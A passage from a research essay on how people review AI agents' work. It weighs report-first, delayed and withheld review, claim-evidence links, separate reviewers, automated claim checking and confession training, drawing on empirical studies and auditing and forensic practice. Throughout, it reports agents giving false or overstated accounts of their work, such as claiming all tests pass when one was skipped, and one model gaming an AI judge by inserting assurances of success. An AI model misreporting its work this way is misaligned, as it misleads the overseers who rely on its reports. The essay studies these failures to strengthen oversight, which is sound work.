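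*HANSEL* (2026) reports a similar test, in which people checked a web agent's answers with or without links to the evidence. When the agent was wrong, people submitted a correct answer 68% of the time with the links and 61% without. When it was right, they did so 96% of the time with the links and 89% without. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but the links did not seem to make people accept more wrong answers.

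### Checks that could not have exposed the fault

Reviewers can also actively check an agent's work and still miss a fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the fault unfixed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

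In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. A reviewer could find this fault by testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should bring the total to zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

Participants did something beyond running the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they tested a risk specific to the task in only 40, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 of those 35 cases and misread the evidence in the other five. They fixed the fault in 26 of the 35, and fixed two more faults without a targeted test. So most failures happened because people never tested the requirement that the code broke.

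If reading a report first does harm in work like this, it may therefore do so mainly by influencing what people decide to test. A reviewer who has read that the code handles charges and cancellations may test those two and forget refunds. This is speculation, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary what the agent wrote. However, the supplied checks played much the same role as a statement that all tests pass. One participant recalled of the example tests and the supplied checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

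Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The longer time includes the work of fixing the fault, so the difference does not by itself show that people miss faults because they are saving effort.

### Comparing the result with the request

Trace2Flow is a research tool that turns the trace of a finished task into a diagram of connected steps. Users can view each step's inputs and outputs and run the step again. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this diagram, which they call a workflow, helps people judge an agent's work.

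The 20 participants used AI agents at least weekly. In the chat condition, they saw the original prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress, its final response and the files or messages it had produced. In the workflow condition, they could also open the diagram. Everyone worked under both conditions with different tasks, for a total of 46 sessions. Participants correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%). The difference was statistically significant.

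The workflow helped most when the fault affected the structure of the process. In one task, the prompt had mixed up which news articles should go to the messaging service Slack and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six participants noticed with the workflow, compared with one of six without it. The workflow helped less when the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location, because the diagram didn't show whether the place existed. Three of six participants noticed that fault with the workflow, compared with two of six without it.

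The researchers also used screen recordings to classify how people had checked the work. The table gives the number of sessions that ended in a correct judgment:

| How participants checked | Chat condition | Workflow condition |
|---|---|---|
| No observable pattern | 0 of 3 | – |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 | – |
| Looked only at the workflow | – | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both, but separately | – | 4 of 8 |
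| Compared sources with each other | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

Cross-checking mattered because each source could look fine by itself. One participant who wrongly approved the CV task had seen three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, "so I assumed it worked". One of the entries was wrong, but to find the error the participant would have had to compare the entry with the CV and the hiring criteria.

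Participants who looked only at the output were right once in ten sessions, so opening the artifact first may achieve little unless the reviewer also compares it with the request. But participants chose for themselves whether to cross-check. Careful participants may have done it more often, and some may have started because they already suspected an error.

Reading order cannot explain the 35-point gap between the conditions, because participants in both watched the same run in the chat window and saw the same final response. Those using the workflow then received additional information. Cross-checking was only slightly more common with the workflow (13 sessions compared with 10), so most of the gain came from people succeeding more often when they checked.

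Every run also contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore cannot show whether the workflow made people more discerning or just more suspicious. In two of the four tasks, the error was in the prompt, so the agent could have truthfully reported following its instructions while still delivering the wrong result.

### Errors planted in an agent's research paper

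In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on a much longer piece of work. DiscoveryAgent is a system that carries out scientific research on a computer and saves a record of every step. The researchers took an unfinished project on predicting the effects of protein mutations and had AI agents write it up as an academic paper. They then planted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the records, excluding any errors that were obvious or almost impossible to find.

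Eight participants each had an hour to find errors. Four, chosen at random, received the paper and the code and were not allowed to use AI tools. The other four also received the work records and an AI auditor that could search them and answer questions.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
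| Different planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Share of the 36 errors found per reviewer | 0.7% | 9.7% |

The difference is large, but the groups differed in both whether they had an AI assistant and whether the records were available. An assistant with access only to the code might have helped almost as much, or the records might have helped without an assistant. None of the difference can be due to reading order, because both groups had the paper from the start. The planted errors were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it, so a reviewer who never saw the paper could not have found them.

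Even the better-equipped reviewers missed about 90% of the planted errors in the hour they had. Their other 19 findings may include real errors that nobody had planted. The auditor could also be wrong. In one session, it reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when the participant pointed to evidence in a figure.

A separate test without human reviewers isolates the value of the records. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on another project, which classified stars, and corrupted 25 of them. They then asked an AI auditor to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They repeated this with five different selections of corrupted claims and scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision and recall:

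F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the trace, the best auditor scored 0.965. With only the report, the same auditor scored 0.268.

This is strong evidence that the auditor needed the trace to check the report, but the lower score does not mean that the auditor believed the corrupted claims. Flagging all 50 claims would have given a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so an auditor that scored 0.268 must have left most of the corrupted claims unflagged. It may have labelled many of them "uncertain", a sensible answer without evidence, but the researchers counted only "misrepresented" as a detection.

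### The experiment that is still missing

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomises whether or when human reviewers see an agent's self-report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a September 2026 paper on agents' summaries, describes studies of how people read agents' traces, but these compare interfaces and oversight strategies or examine how developers normally work. In October, Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled studies of automation bias among people who review AI-written pull requests.

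*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment fairly close to this question. People judged whether an AI's answers about a document were correct, using the document alone, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation. Those with the explanation relied more on the AI and were worse at detecting its errors than those with only the document, although their overall accuracy was no lower. But everyone saw the AI's answer, and the explanation was not an agent's account of its own work. The closest design is still the financial auditing experiment in which Pike and colleagues varied when auditors saw a client's profit figure.

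The invented login task can serve to describe what is missing. Reviewers would all receive the original request, which was to limit failed logins per account. The experimenters would randomly assign them to report-first review, artifact-first review or no report, and would combine the code with different reports:

| What the code does | What the report contains | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Counts attempts per session (faulty) | "Limit of five attempts per account added" | Whether a false claim hides the fault |
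| Counts attempts per session (faulty) | "Limit of five attempts added" | Whether an omission hides it |
| Counts attempts per session (faulty) | "Limit of five attempts per session added" | Whether an accurate mention helps, and whether the help survives a delay |
| Counts attempts per account (sound) | "Limit of five attempts per account added" | How often reviewers raise false alarms |

The faulty code should also contain a second fault that no report mentions. For example, the counter might not reset after a successful login, so occasional typing mistakes eventually lock customers out. If report-first reviewers miss the session fault more often but not the second fault, the claim about the limit is probably responsible. If they miss both more often, the report may have reassured them in general or led them to stop early.

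Until artifact-first reviewers open the report, they do the same job as reviewers who never get one. The two groups' first judgments should therefore be about equally good, unless people try less hard because they know a report is coming. The no-report group is more useful for comparing second judgments, and it should get an equally long second look at the code. Otherwise, artifact-first reviewers might do better just because they had more time. Report-first reviewers should also write down their findings at the times of the first and second judgments.

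The experimenters would have to remove the agent's claims from everything reviewers see before the report, though they could leave in raw test output. With the pizza log, for example, a reviewer in the no-report group who read "added a per-account limit" in the trace, a commit message or a code comment would effectively have read the report.

The choice of faults also matters. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed the hidden fault ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A fault that almost everybody misses or finds cannot reveal an effect of reading order, so experimenters should test the faults first and keep those that about half of reviewers find. Planted faults may also look more suspicious than natural ones. An AI reviewer that Lijo allowed a single lookup caught 32% of planted errors in financial briefs, about twice as many as a random lookup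 would have. Including some real agent faults would reduce this problem.

To keep reviewers from expecting a trick in every task, about a third of the reports could be misleading, which is close to the 37% that Yang and colleagues found.

The experimenters would also need to record reviewing time and have graders decide whether each finding identifies a real fault, without knowing which group the reviewer was in. The graders should investigate findings that match no planted fault before counting them as false alarms, since the DiscoveryAgent reviews show how common such findings can be.

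### How many reviewers the experiment needs

Suppose that artifact-first reviewers find the session fault 50% of the time and report-first reviewers 35% of the time. An experiment has 80% power if it would detect a difference of this size in 80% of repetitions, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. When each reviewer supplies one judgment, the number needed in each group is about

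n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. Here,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 166

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 170 reviewers per group, or about 340 for two groups and about 510 for three. Each group would need about 390 reviewers if the true difference were only 10 points, and about 40 if it were 30 points.

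The existing studies are much smaller. Even if all 46 Trace2Flow sessions had come from different people, an experiment of that size would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35%. With four reviewers per group, as in the DiscoveryAgent study, the chance would be barely higher than the 5% expected if there were no difference, so a null result would be almost no evidence about the effect of reading order.

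Having each person review several changes would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than one might hope, because a careful reviewer tends to do well on all of them. If each person reviews m changes and the correlation between that person's results is ρ, the total number of reviews has to rise by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person reviews four changes and the correlation is 0.2, this factor is 1.6, so each group would need 272 reviews, or 68 people. People also learn during an experiment. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Someone who has caught a false report may read the next with unusual suspicion, so each person's first review would be the most informative.

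The figure of 170 people per group also covers only one kind of report. Testing whether reading order matters 15 points more for false reports than for accurate ones would take about 340 people in each of four groups, or more than 1,300 in total. A sensible first experiment would probably use only the false claim about the session fault, and give each person one faulty change and one sound change to measure false alarms in the same people. It would need two groups of 170, or 340 people in total, which is ambitious but not unrealistic, since Singh and colleagues recruited 385 developers for their experiment on labels.

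A company could get a larger sample by running the experiment on its own code review page. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials in which reviews took 5.5% longer when reviewers could see AI-written patches, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when the page kept the patches collapsed. The company could similarly collapse agents' descriptions for a random half of pull requests until the reviewer has given a first judgment. But nobody would know how many faults the real changes contained, so the company could count only those found later.

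## Whether to hide, delay or restructure the report

Nobody has run the experiment that would show whether reading order matters, but organisations that use agents still have to review the work. They have five main options. The reviewer can read the report first, never see it, or see it only after recording findings about the artifact. The organisation can also make the agent split its report into separate claims, each linked to evidence, or give the artifact to one reviewer and the report to another.

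The table applies these options to the invented login task. In that task, the code limits login attempts per session instead of per account, and the agent reports "all tests pass" without mentioning that a test was skipped.

| Procedure | The per-session fault | The false claim about tests | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report first | Reviewer may see a counter that stops at five and move on | Reviewer can compare it with the test output | Possible anchoring | Indirect and mixed |
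| Report withheld | Reviewer compares the code with the request | Nobody checks it | Loses explanations and warnings | One weak test with AI reviewers |
| Report delayed | As above, but the reviewer may later drop the objection | Reviewer can check it after recording findings | An extra step in every review | Strong in one auditing experiment, weak elsewhere |
| Claims linked to evidence | Visible only if the claim has to state its conditions | The link leads to the skipped test | More links to follow | Small studies, no clear gain in detection |
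| Separate reviewers | First reviewer compares the code with the request | Second reviewer compares the claim with the trace | Two people's time | No direct test |

Delaying the report looks like the best default for changes that could do serious damage, because the reviewer examines the work before reading the report and still has the report for the final decision. There is little evidence for this outside auditing, though. For a small change that is easy to undo, reading the report first is probably fine.

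### The case for reading the report first

A reviewer needs to know what a change is for, and the code alone may not reveal it.

Large changes are also very hard to read without a guide. Suppose an agent has edited 40 files and the reviewer has half an hour. In the search model from Lijo's paper, if a particular fault takes κ minutes to find on average, the reviewer's chance of finding it in time is

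1 − e^(−30/κ)

If κ is 40 minutes without a guide and 20 minutes with one, the guide raises the chance of finding a fault from 53% to 78%. To cancel this gain, anchoring would have to make the guided reviewer miss about a third of the faults they would otherwise find.

Agents also sometimes use their reports to admit problems in their work. A reviewer who reads the admission last may have spent the half hour on the wrong files. People often make less use of good advice when it arrives after they have made up their minds.

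Busy reviewers may also undermine a procedure that delays the report. If they have to record findings before they can see the report, some will type "looks fine" after ten seconds to unlock it. They then still read the report before examining the work, and the organisation wrongly believes that somebody has examined the work independently.

These are good arguments for giving reviewers information early, but most of that information is not a claim of success. An organisation could show reviewers the original request and a neutral list of changed files, and hold back statements that the work is complete, correct or tested. For the login task, the briefing might contain the request for a limit per account, the names of three changed files, the number of lines changed in each, and instructions for running the tests. This might even guide reviewers better than the agent's message, because the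 request contains the word "account" and the message doesn't.

A program should produce the list of changed files, since an agent can misreport what it changed. For a large change, reviewers may need more guidance than this list, but a reading order suggested by the agent could steer them away from whatever it overlooked.

Warnings could go in the early briefing too. An admission such as "I have not checked whether the limit survives a new session" points the reviewer to a possible fault. In Liu and Gao's experiment with AI reviewers, even false warnings did little harm, while false assurances made several models miss vulnerabilities. A short list of admitted problems could still lead reviewers to assume that everything else is fine, and nobody seems to have tested splitting a report this way with human reviewers.

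### What auditing standards require

Auditors already have a rule against simply starting from the client's figure. Bell and Wright explain that the American standard-setters included wording about independent expectations because research suggested that unaudited balances influenced auditors too much. They also advise auditors to think of possible explanations for an unexpected change before asking management, because a plausible but wrong explanation can use up the time for considering others.

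The wording still appears in *AS 2305*, the current standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies. The standard describes comparing recorded amounts with "expectations developed by the auditor". Auditors may base these on earlier periods, budgets, industry data, non-financial information such as the number of employees, or relationships among figures within the same period. When this procedure is the main test of an important item, the auditor should document the expectation and how it compared with the recorded amount.

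This is weaker than artifact-first review. An auditor may estimate this year's profit from this year's reported sales, after testing the controls over the sales figure or otherwise checking that it is complete and accurate. The standard also doesn't forbid looking at the reported profit first, so an auditor could produce an estimate close to it and still honestly document the estimate as independent.

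In June 2024 the board proposed a stricter rule, which PCAOB's project page *Substantive Analytical Procedures* lists only as a proposal. According to the page, auditors would not be allowed to develop an expectation from the company's own amount or from information based on it, a practice the board calls "circular auditing". The rule would restrict what auditors use but not what they see. This gap matters because Earley and colleagues found that management's influence on auditors was unintentional, and people cannot reliably avoid an influence they don't notice.

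The proposal also raises the question of what to keep out. In its *Comment Letter* (2024), the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the audit profession, asked the board to define "company's amount" more clearly and distinguish it from other recorded balances and information prepared by the company. Reviewers of agents' work would have the same difficulty. A test called "limit_applies_per_account" contains a claim, and so may a commit message or code comment. Removing all of them would make the code harder to read and hide part of the artifact.

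Pike and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for delay, but they write that in practice it isn't possible simply to require auditors to form expectations before they view any current-year figures. Instead, they recommend research on decision aids that direct auditors' attention to relevant information and away from the client's balance.

Delaying the report should be easier for agents' work in one respect, because a review page can keep the description collapsed until the reviewer has submitted findings. It will not work for every reviewer, because a developer who gave the agent its task has often read the closing message in the chat before opening the code, and a colleague may get the description in a notification email. Delay is therefore most practical when a second person reviews a pull request.

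### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic science has a more detailed procedure for this problem. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear print needs both, but may read the suspect's features into the smudge. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on working from the evidence to the suspect partly because it had mistakenly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official investigation had found that circular reasoning contributed to that error.

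Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, and four co-authors propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence alone and documents what it shows.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in that analysis.
3. The examiner then sees the reference material, such as the suspect's fingerprint, and makes the comparison.
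4. The examiner may revise the first analysis only within set limits, and documents any changes.

An earlier version, called sequential unmasking, allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made an erroneous identification had made substantial revisions after seeing the reference print. But they reject a complete ban on changes, because the reference material can expose an oversight.

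They suggest several limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but either forbid changes to confident ones or require review by a second examiner who hasn't seen the reference material. If the first analysis contains many uncertain judgments, several examiners could assess the evidence independently and agree on an interpretation before any of them sees the reference material.

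A code reviewer could do the same with the login change. Before opening the agent's report, they might write "attempts are counted per session, certain" and "error message may be unclear, unsure". They could drop the second objection if the report explained the wording. Even if the report said "all tests pass", they could drop the first only if a colleague who hasn't read the report agreed that it was wrong, or if a test that starts a new session after five failures passed.

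The later version, Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E), covers forensic decisions that don't involve a comparison with reference material. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should begin with the evidence itself and then receive other relevant information in order, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist, for instance, would examine the body before learning about the circumstances of the death. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet to help laboratories apply these criteria in real cases.

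By these criteria, the login reviewer should probably see the request first, then the code, the raw test output, and finally the agent's claims. They also suggest which parts of a report to hide and which to delay. Forensic laboratories can use a case manager who knows the whole case, keeps irrelevant information from the examiner, and delays information that is relevant but potentially biasing. A sentence such as "I am confident this is ready for production" adds nothing a reviewer can check, so a program could remove it permanently. "All tests pass" is relevant and checkable, so the reviewer should see it, but late.

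One practical objection is that investigators often can't avoid the biasing information. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a literature review, notes that it is unclear how LSU-E could work for crime scene examination, where investigators would have to form an impression before receiving any context. Somebody usually has to tell them what kind of incident to expect. Developers who supervise their own agents are in a similar position.

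### Whether delay protects the final judgment

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, ran a preregistered test of the sequencing part of LSU-E, with disappointing results. They asked 308 people, mostly without experience in risk assessment, to score a fictional sex offender on a standard scale that predicts reoffending. The participants then learned that the correct score meant a below-average risk, and decided whether to depart from that score in their own assessment. Some also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim.

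| When participants read the irrelevant details | Participants | Departed from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 106 | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 99 | 76% |
| After using the scale and learning the score | 103 | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were towards a higher risk. Withholding the details reduced these departures substantially, but delaying the details made almost no difference. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if delay had no effect as if it reduced the bias. After the researchers excluded people who had used the scale incorrectly, this ratio fell to 2.75, which is fairly weak evidence that delay had no effect.

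In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere answer three objections from Kukucka and Quigley-McBride. The critics argue that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information, not just present it late. Oberlader and Verschuere respond that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on what is relevant and often use such details anyway. The critics also object that real experts never learn the correct score halfway through, and that the experiment couldn't show how people's thinking changed. Oberlader and Verschuere accept that revealing the score made the task less realistic, but say it gave everybody the same starting point. They also agree that future studies should test experts and the other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting changes.

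The result is still a serious warning for artifact-first review. These participants had the correct score in front of them when they read the irrelevant details, and most of them departed from it. A reviewer who has correctly written down the session problem could similarly abandon that finding after reading a confidently worded report. But the participants hadn't given an overall judgment before they read the details, and they could depart freely from the score. So the experiment tested the order of information without the limits on revision that Dror and colleagues consider important.

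People also revise their own judgments when they learn what others think. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which medical school faculty scored grant applications and then saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores, setting them at random above or below the participant's own. 47% of participants changed their scores, and all but one of the changes went towards the invented scores. Some participants may have changed their scores only to reach agreement, as grant reviewers usually should, and not because they had changed their minds about the applications.

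A rule against withdrawing objections would counter this but lead to more false alarms. In the invented example of 100 changes from the discussion of AI advice, reviewers who saw a favourable report after their first judgment withdrew about three correct objections and ten mistaken ones. The rule would keep all 13. If a missed fault wastes ten hours and a false alarm wastes one, the rule saves about 30 hours and wastes about 10. If a false alarm wastes more than three hours, it's better to let reviewers change their minds.

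### Withholding the report altogether

Academic conferences have handled a paper's earlier reviews in different ways, according to Stelmakh and colleagues. In 2020 the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI required anyone resubmitting a rejected paper to put its earlier reviews at the front of the submission file, so that reviewers would see them before the paper. In 2017 the statistics conference AISTATS waited until the initial reviewing had finished before sharing reviews from some other conferences with senior committee members.

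Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether knowing about an earlier rejection affects reviewers. They recruited mostly master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, and told them that good reviews would earn an invitation to review for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The participants didn't know the experiment had another purpose. 133 people each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers, and a randomly chosen group learned from a checklist that a similar conference had rejected the paper.

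These reviewers gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 1.30. Among the specific criteria, the difference was largest for quality. The result is useful here because the participants judged finished work in detail over several weeks, rather than guessing a number after seeing a wheel of fortune. Careful reading evidently did not remove the influence of what they had learned beforehand.

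The researchers assigned the information about rejection at random, so it revealed nothing about the paper. In ordinary reviewing, lower scores could partly be a sensible response, since a paper that another conference has rejected will on average be worse than one without that history. The experiment measured scores, not the discovery of faults, and a rejection makes reviewers harsher, while an agent's report usually reassures them. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that organisers may want to hide the history at first so that reviewers form their own opinions. Their experiment had no group that learned of the rejection late, so it supports hiding the information at the start but cannot show whether revealing it later is safe.

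Hiding information permanently makes most sense when nobody needs it. The web research conference WSDM, for example, began hiding authors' identities after an experiment found that reviewers favoured famous authors and institutions. An agent's report is more useful than an author's name. If nobody reads it during the review, a false claim such as "all tests pass" stays in the project's history unchecked.

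### Linking each claim to evidence

An organisation can change what the report contains instead of when the reviewer reads it. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should state the version of the work it concerns, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it, and anything still unverified.

One of their cases shows how this would help. An agent tried to fix a plugin that stopped the program OpenCode from starting. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for OpenCode, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that OpenCode should start normally, but the program still froze. In the format that Yang and colleagues suggest, the agent would report the successful test with the stand-in and add that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked". The user would then know what to try next.

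In another case, an agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR" (pull request). But the agent created the fix over an hour after the pull request was merged, so the merged code didn't contain it. A link to the relevant commit, with its time, would have made the mistake fairly easy to see.

For the login task, "all tests pass" would become something like "41 tests passed, one skipped", with a link to the output. The session problem is harder to expose, because a link from "limit of five attempts added" to the counter would only confirm the number five. A format that requires the agent to state its test conditions would work better. The agent would have to write "checked with six wrong passwords in one session", and an alert reviewer would then ask about a second session.

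Links can even make a false claim more convincing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. A link would have led to a real edit, but the page still requested only 100 results, in code the agent hadn't changed. A link to an edit often doesn't show whether the edit worked, and a reviewer who follows only the agent's links will see only the code the agent considered.

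The experimental support is also modest. In the small HANSEL and Magentic-UI studies, links to evidence produced no clear gain in detecting an agent's errors, and the green ticks in Magentic-UI may have made people more confident when they were wrong. Yang and colleagues say the effect of their format on readers' decisions is still untested. The format would combine well with delaying the report, since a reviewer who has already examined the code could use the links to check the report's claims rather than to decide where to look.

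### One reviewer for the work and another for the report

Using two reviewers allows both an independent look and a full set of information. For the login task, the first reviewer would get the request and the code and could find the session problem, while the second would get the report and the trace and would find the skipped test. The second reviewer needs the trace because a report can look consistent when there is nothing to compare it with. DiscoveryAgent's AI auditor did very well at finding corrupted claims with the trace and very badly without it.

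The two reviewers also have to exchange their findings. If the skipped test was the one for new sessions, that fact would turn the first reviewer's suspicion into near certainty. Somebody therefore has to decide who sees what and then combine the results, as the case manager does in a forensic laboratory.

The cost is a second person's time, and that person might do more good by reading the code. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the code finds the session fault half the time. Two such reviewers working independently would find it 75% of the time. If the second person checks the report instead, and this leads them to the fault 30% of the time, the pair finds it in 65% of cases:

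1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65

They would also catch the false claim about the tests, which two code reviewers might never see. So separate human reviewers are worth using mainly when other people will rely on the report itself, for example as evidence of a security check. In most other cases, it would be better to have people review the code and a program check the report.

### Automated claim checking

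Yang and colleagues built such a program, called FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. It takes a report and the records of the work that came before it, compares each claim it can check with those records, and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the researchers' classification of false claims, so it looks for problems such as overstating how much work was completed and using evidence from the wrong version.

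They compared it with a baseline in which the same model simply answered the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The comparison covered 2,356 claims in 409 real reports. The first two rows of the table are counts implied by the published percentages:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (of 484) | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
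| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims. FaithDetector's advantage was 12.64 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 10 to 15. Some of its false alarms came from being too strict. In one case, it flagged an agent for not confirming that a file existed, even though a standard installation command normally creates that file.

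About 21% of all the claims were unfaithful, but only about 3% of those that FaithDetector left unflagged were. This is a very good result for a task that people often skip. But the researchers who designed the detector also labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that the labels may share errors with it. All the reports came from public software projects, so the detector may do less well on a company's private code.

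FaithDetector would probably catch "all tests pass" in the login case, because the trace lists a skipped test. It might also flag "limit of five attempts added" if it treated this as a claim that the agent had done what the company asked. But it checks only the claims in the report, so if the code also failed to reset the counter after a successful login and the report didn't mention resets, it would miss the fault. A report with few claims can therefore pass easily even when the work is bad.

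A clean result could also falsely reassure a reviewer, who might take "no unfaithful claims found" to mean that the code is sound. The organisation should therefore show the result with the delayed report, not with the code. Yang and colleagues recommend using the detector to support human review, not to replace it.

### Training agents to disclose their failures

It would be better still if agents wrote honest reports in the first place. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its main answer, reporting how well it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a failure did not reduce the reward for the main answer, so the model had less to gain from hiding one. The model often confessed to shortcomings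 that it had omitted or lied about in the main answer, although training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

In a confession, the login agent could well mention the skipped test, which it can see in its own records. It would not mention the session problem if it believed the company wanted a limit per session. Training for honesty addresses what an agent knows but leaves out, but many of the false reports Yang and colleagues collected look more like mistaken inferences from real edits and passing tests.

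Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the results of agents' actions. It learned to add assurances of success to its simulated results, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the results more accurate.

Agents could also avoid false claims by claiming very little. One agent in the study reported adding a tooltip in seven places on a website, but in one of them it had done only the preparatory work. A useful correction would list the six finished places and the unfinished one, whereas a vague report of "some tooltip changes" would be safe for the agent but nearly useless to the reviewer. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing evaluators with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one excessively cautious. The task score should be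 the same for all three, and only the accurate report should get a high score for reporting.

If confessions become reliable, reviewers should probably see any admitted failures before they open the code, so that they know where to look. But a confession that admits no failures should stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded what they found, because it would reassure them in much the same way as "all tests pass".
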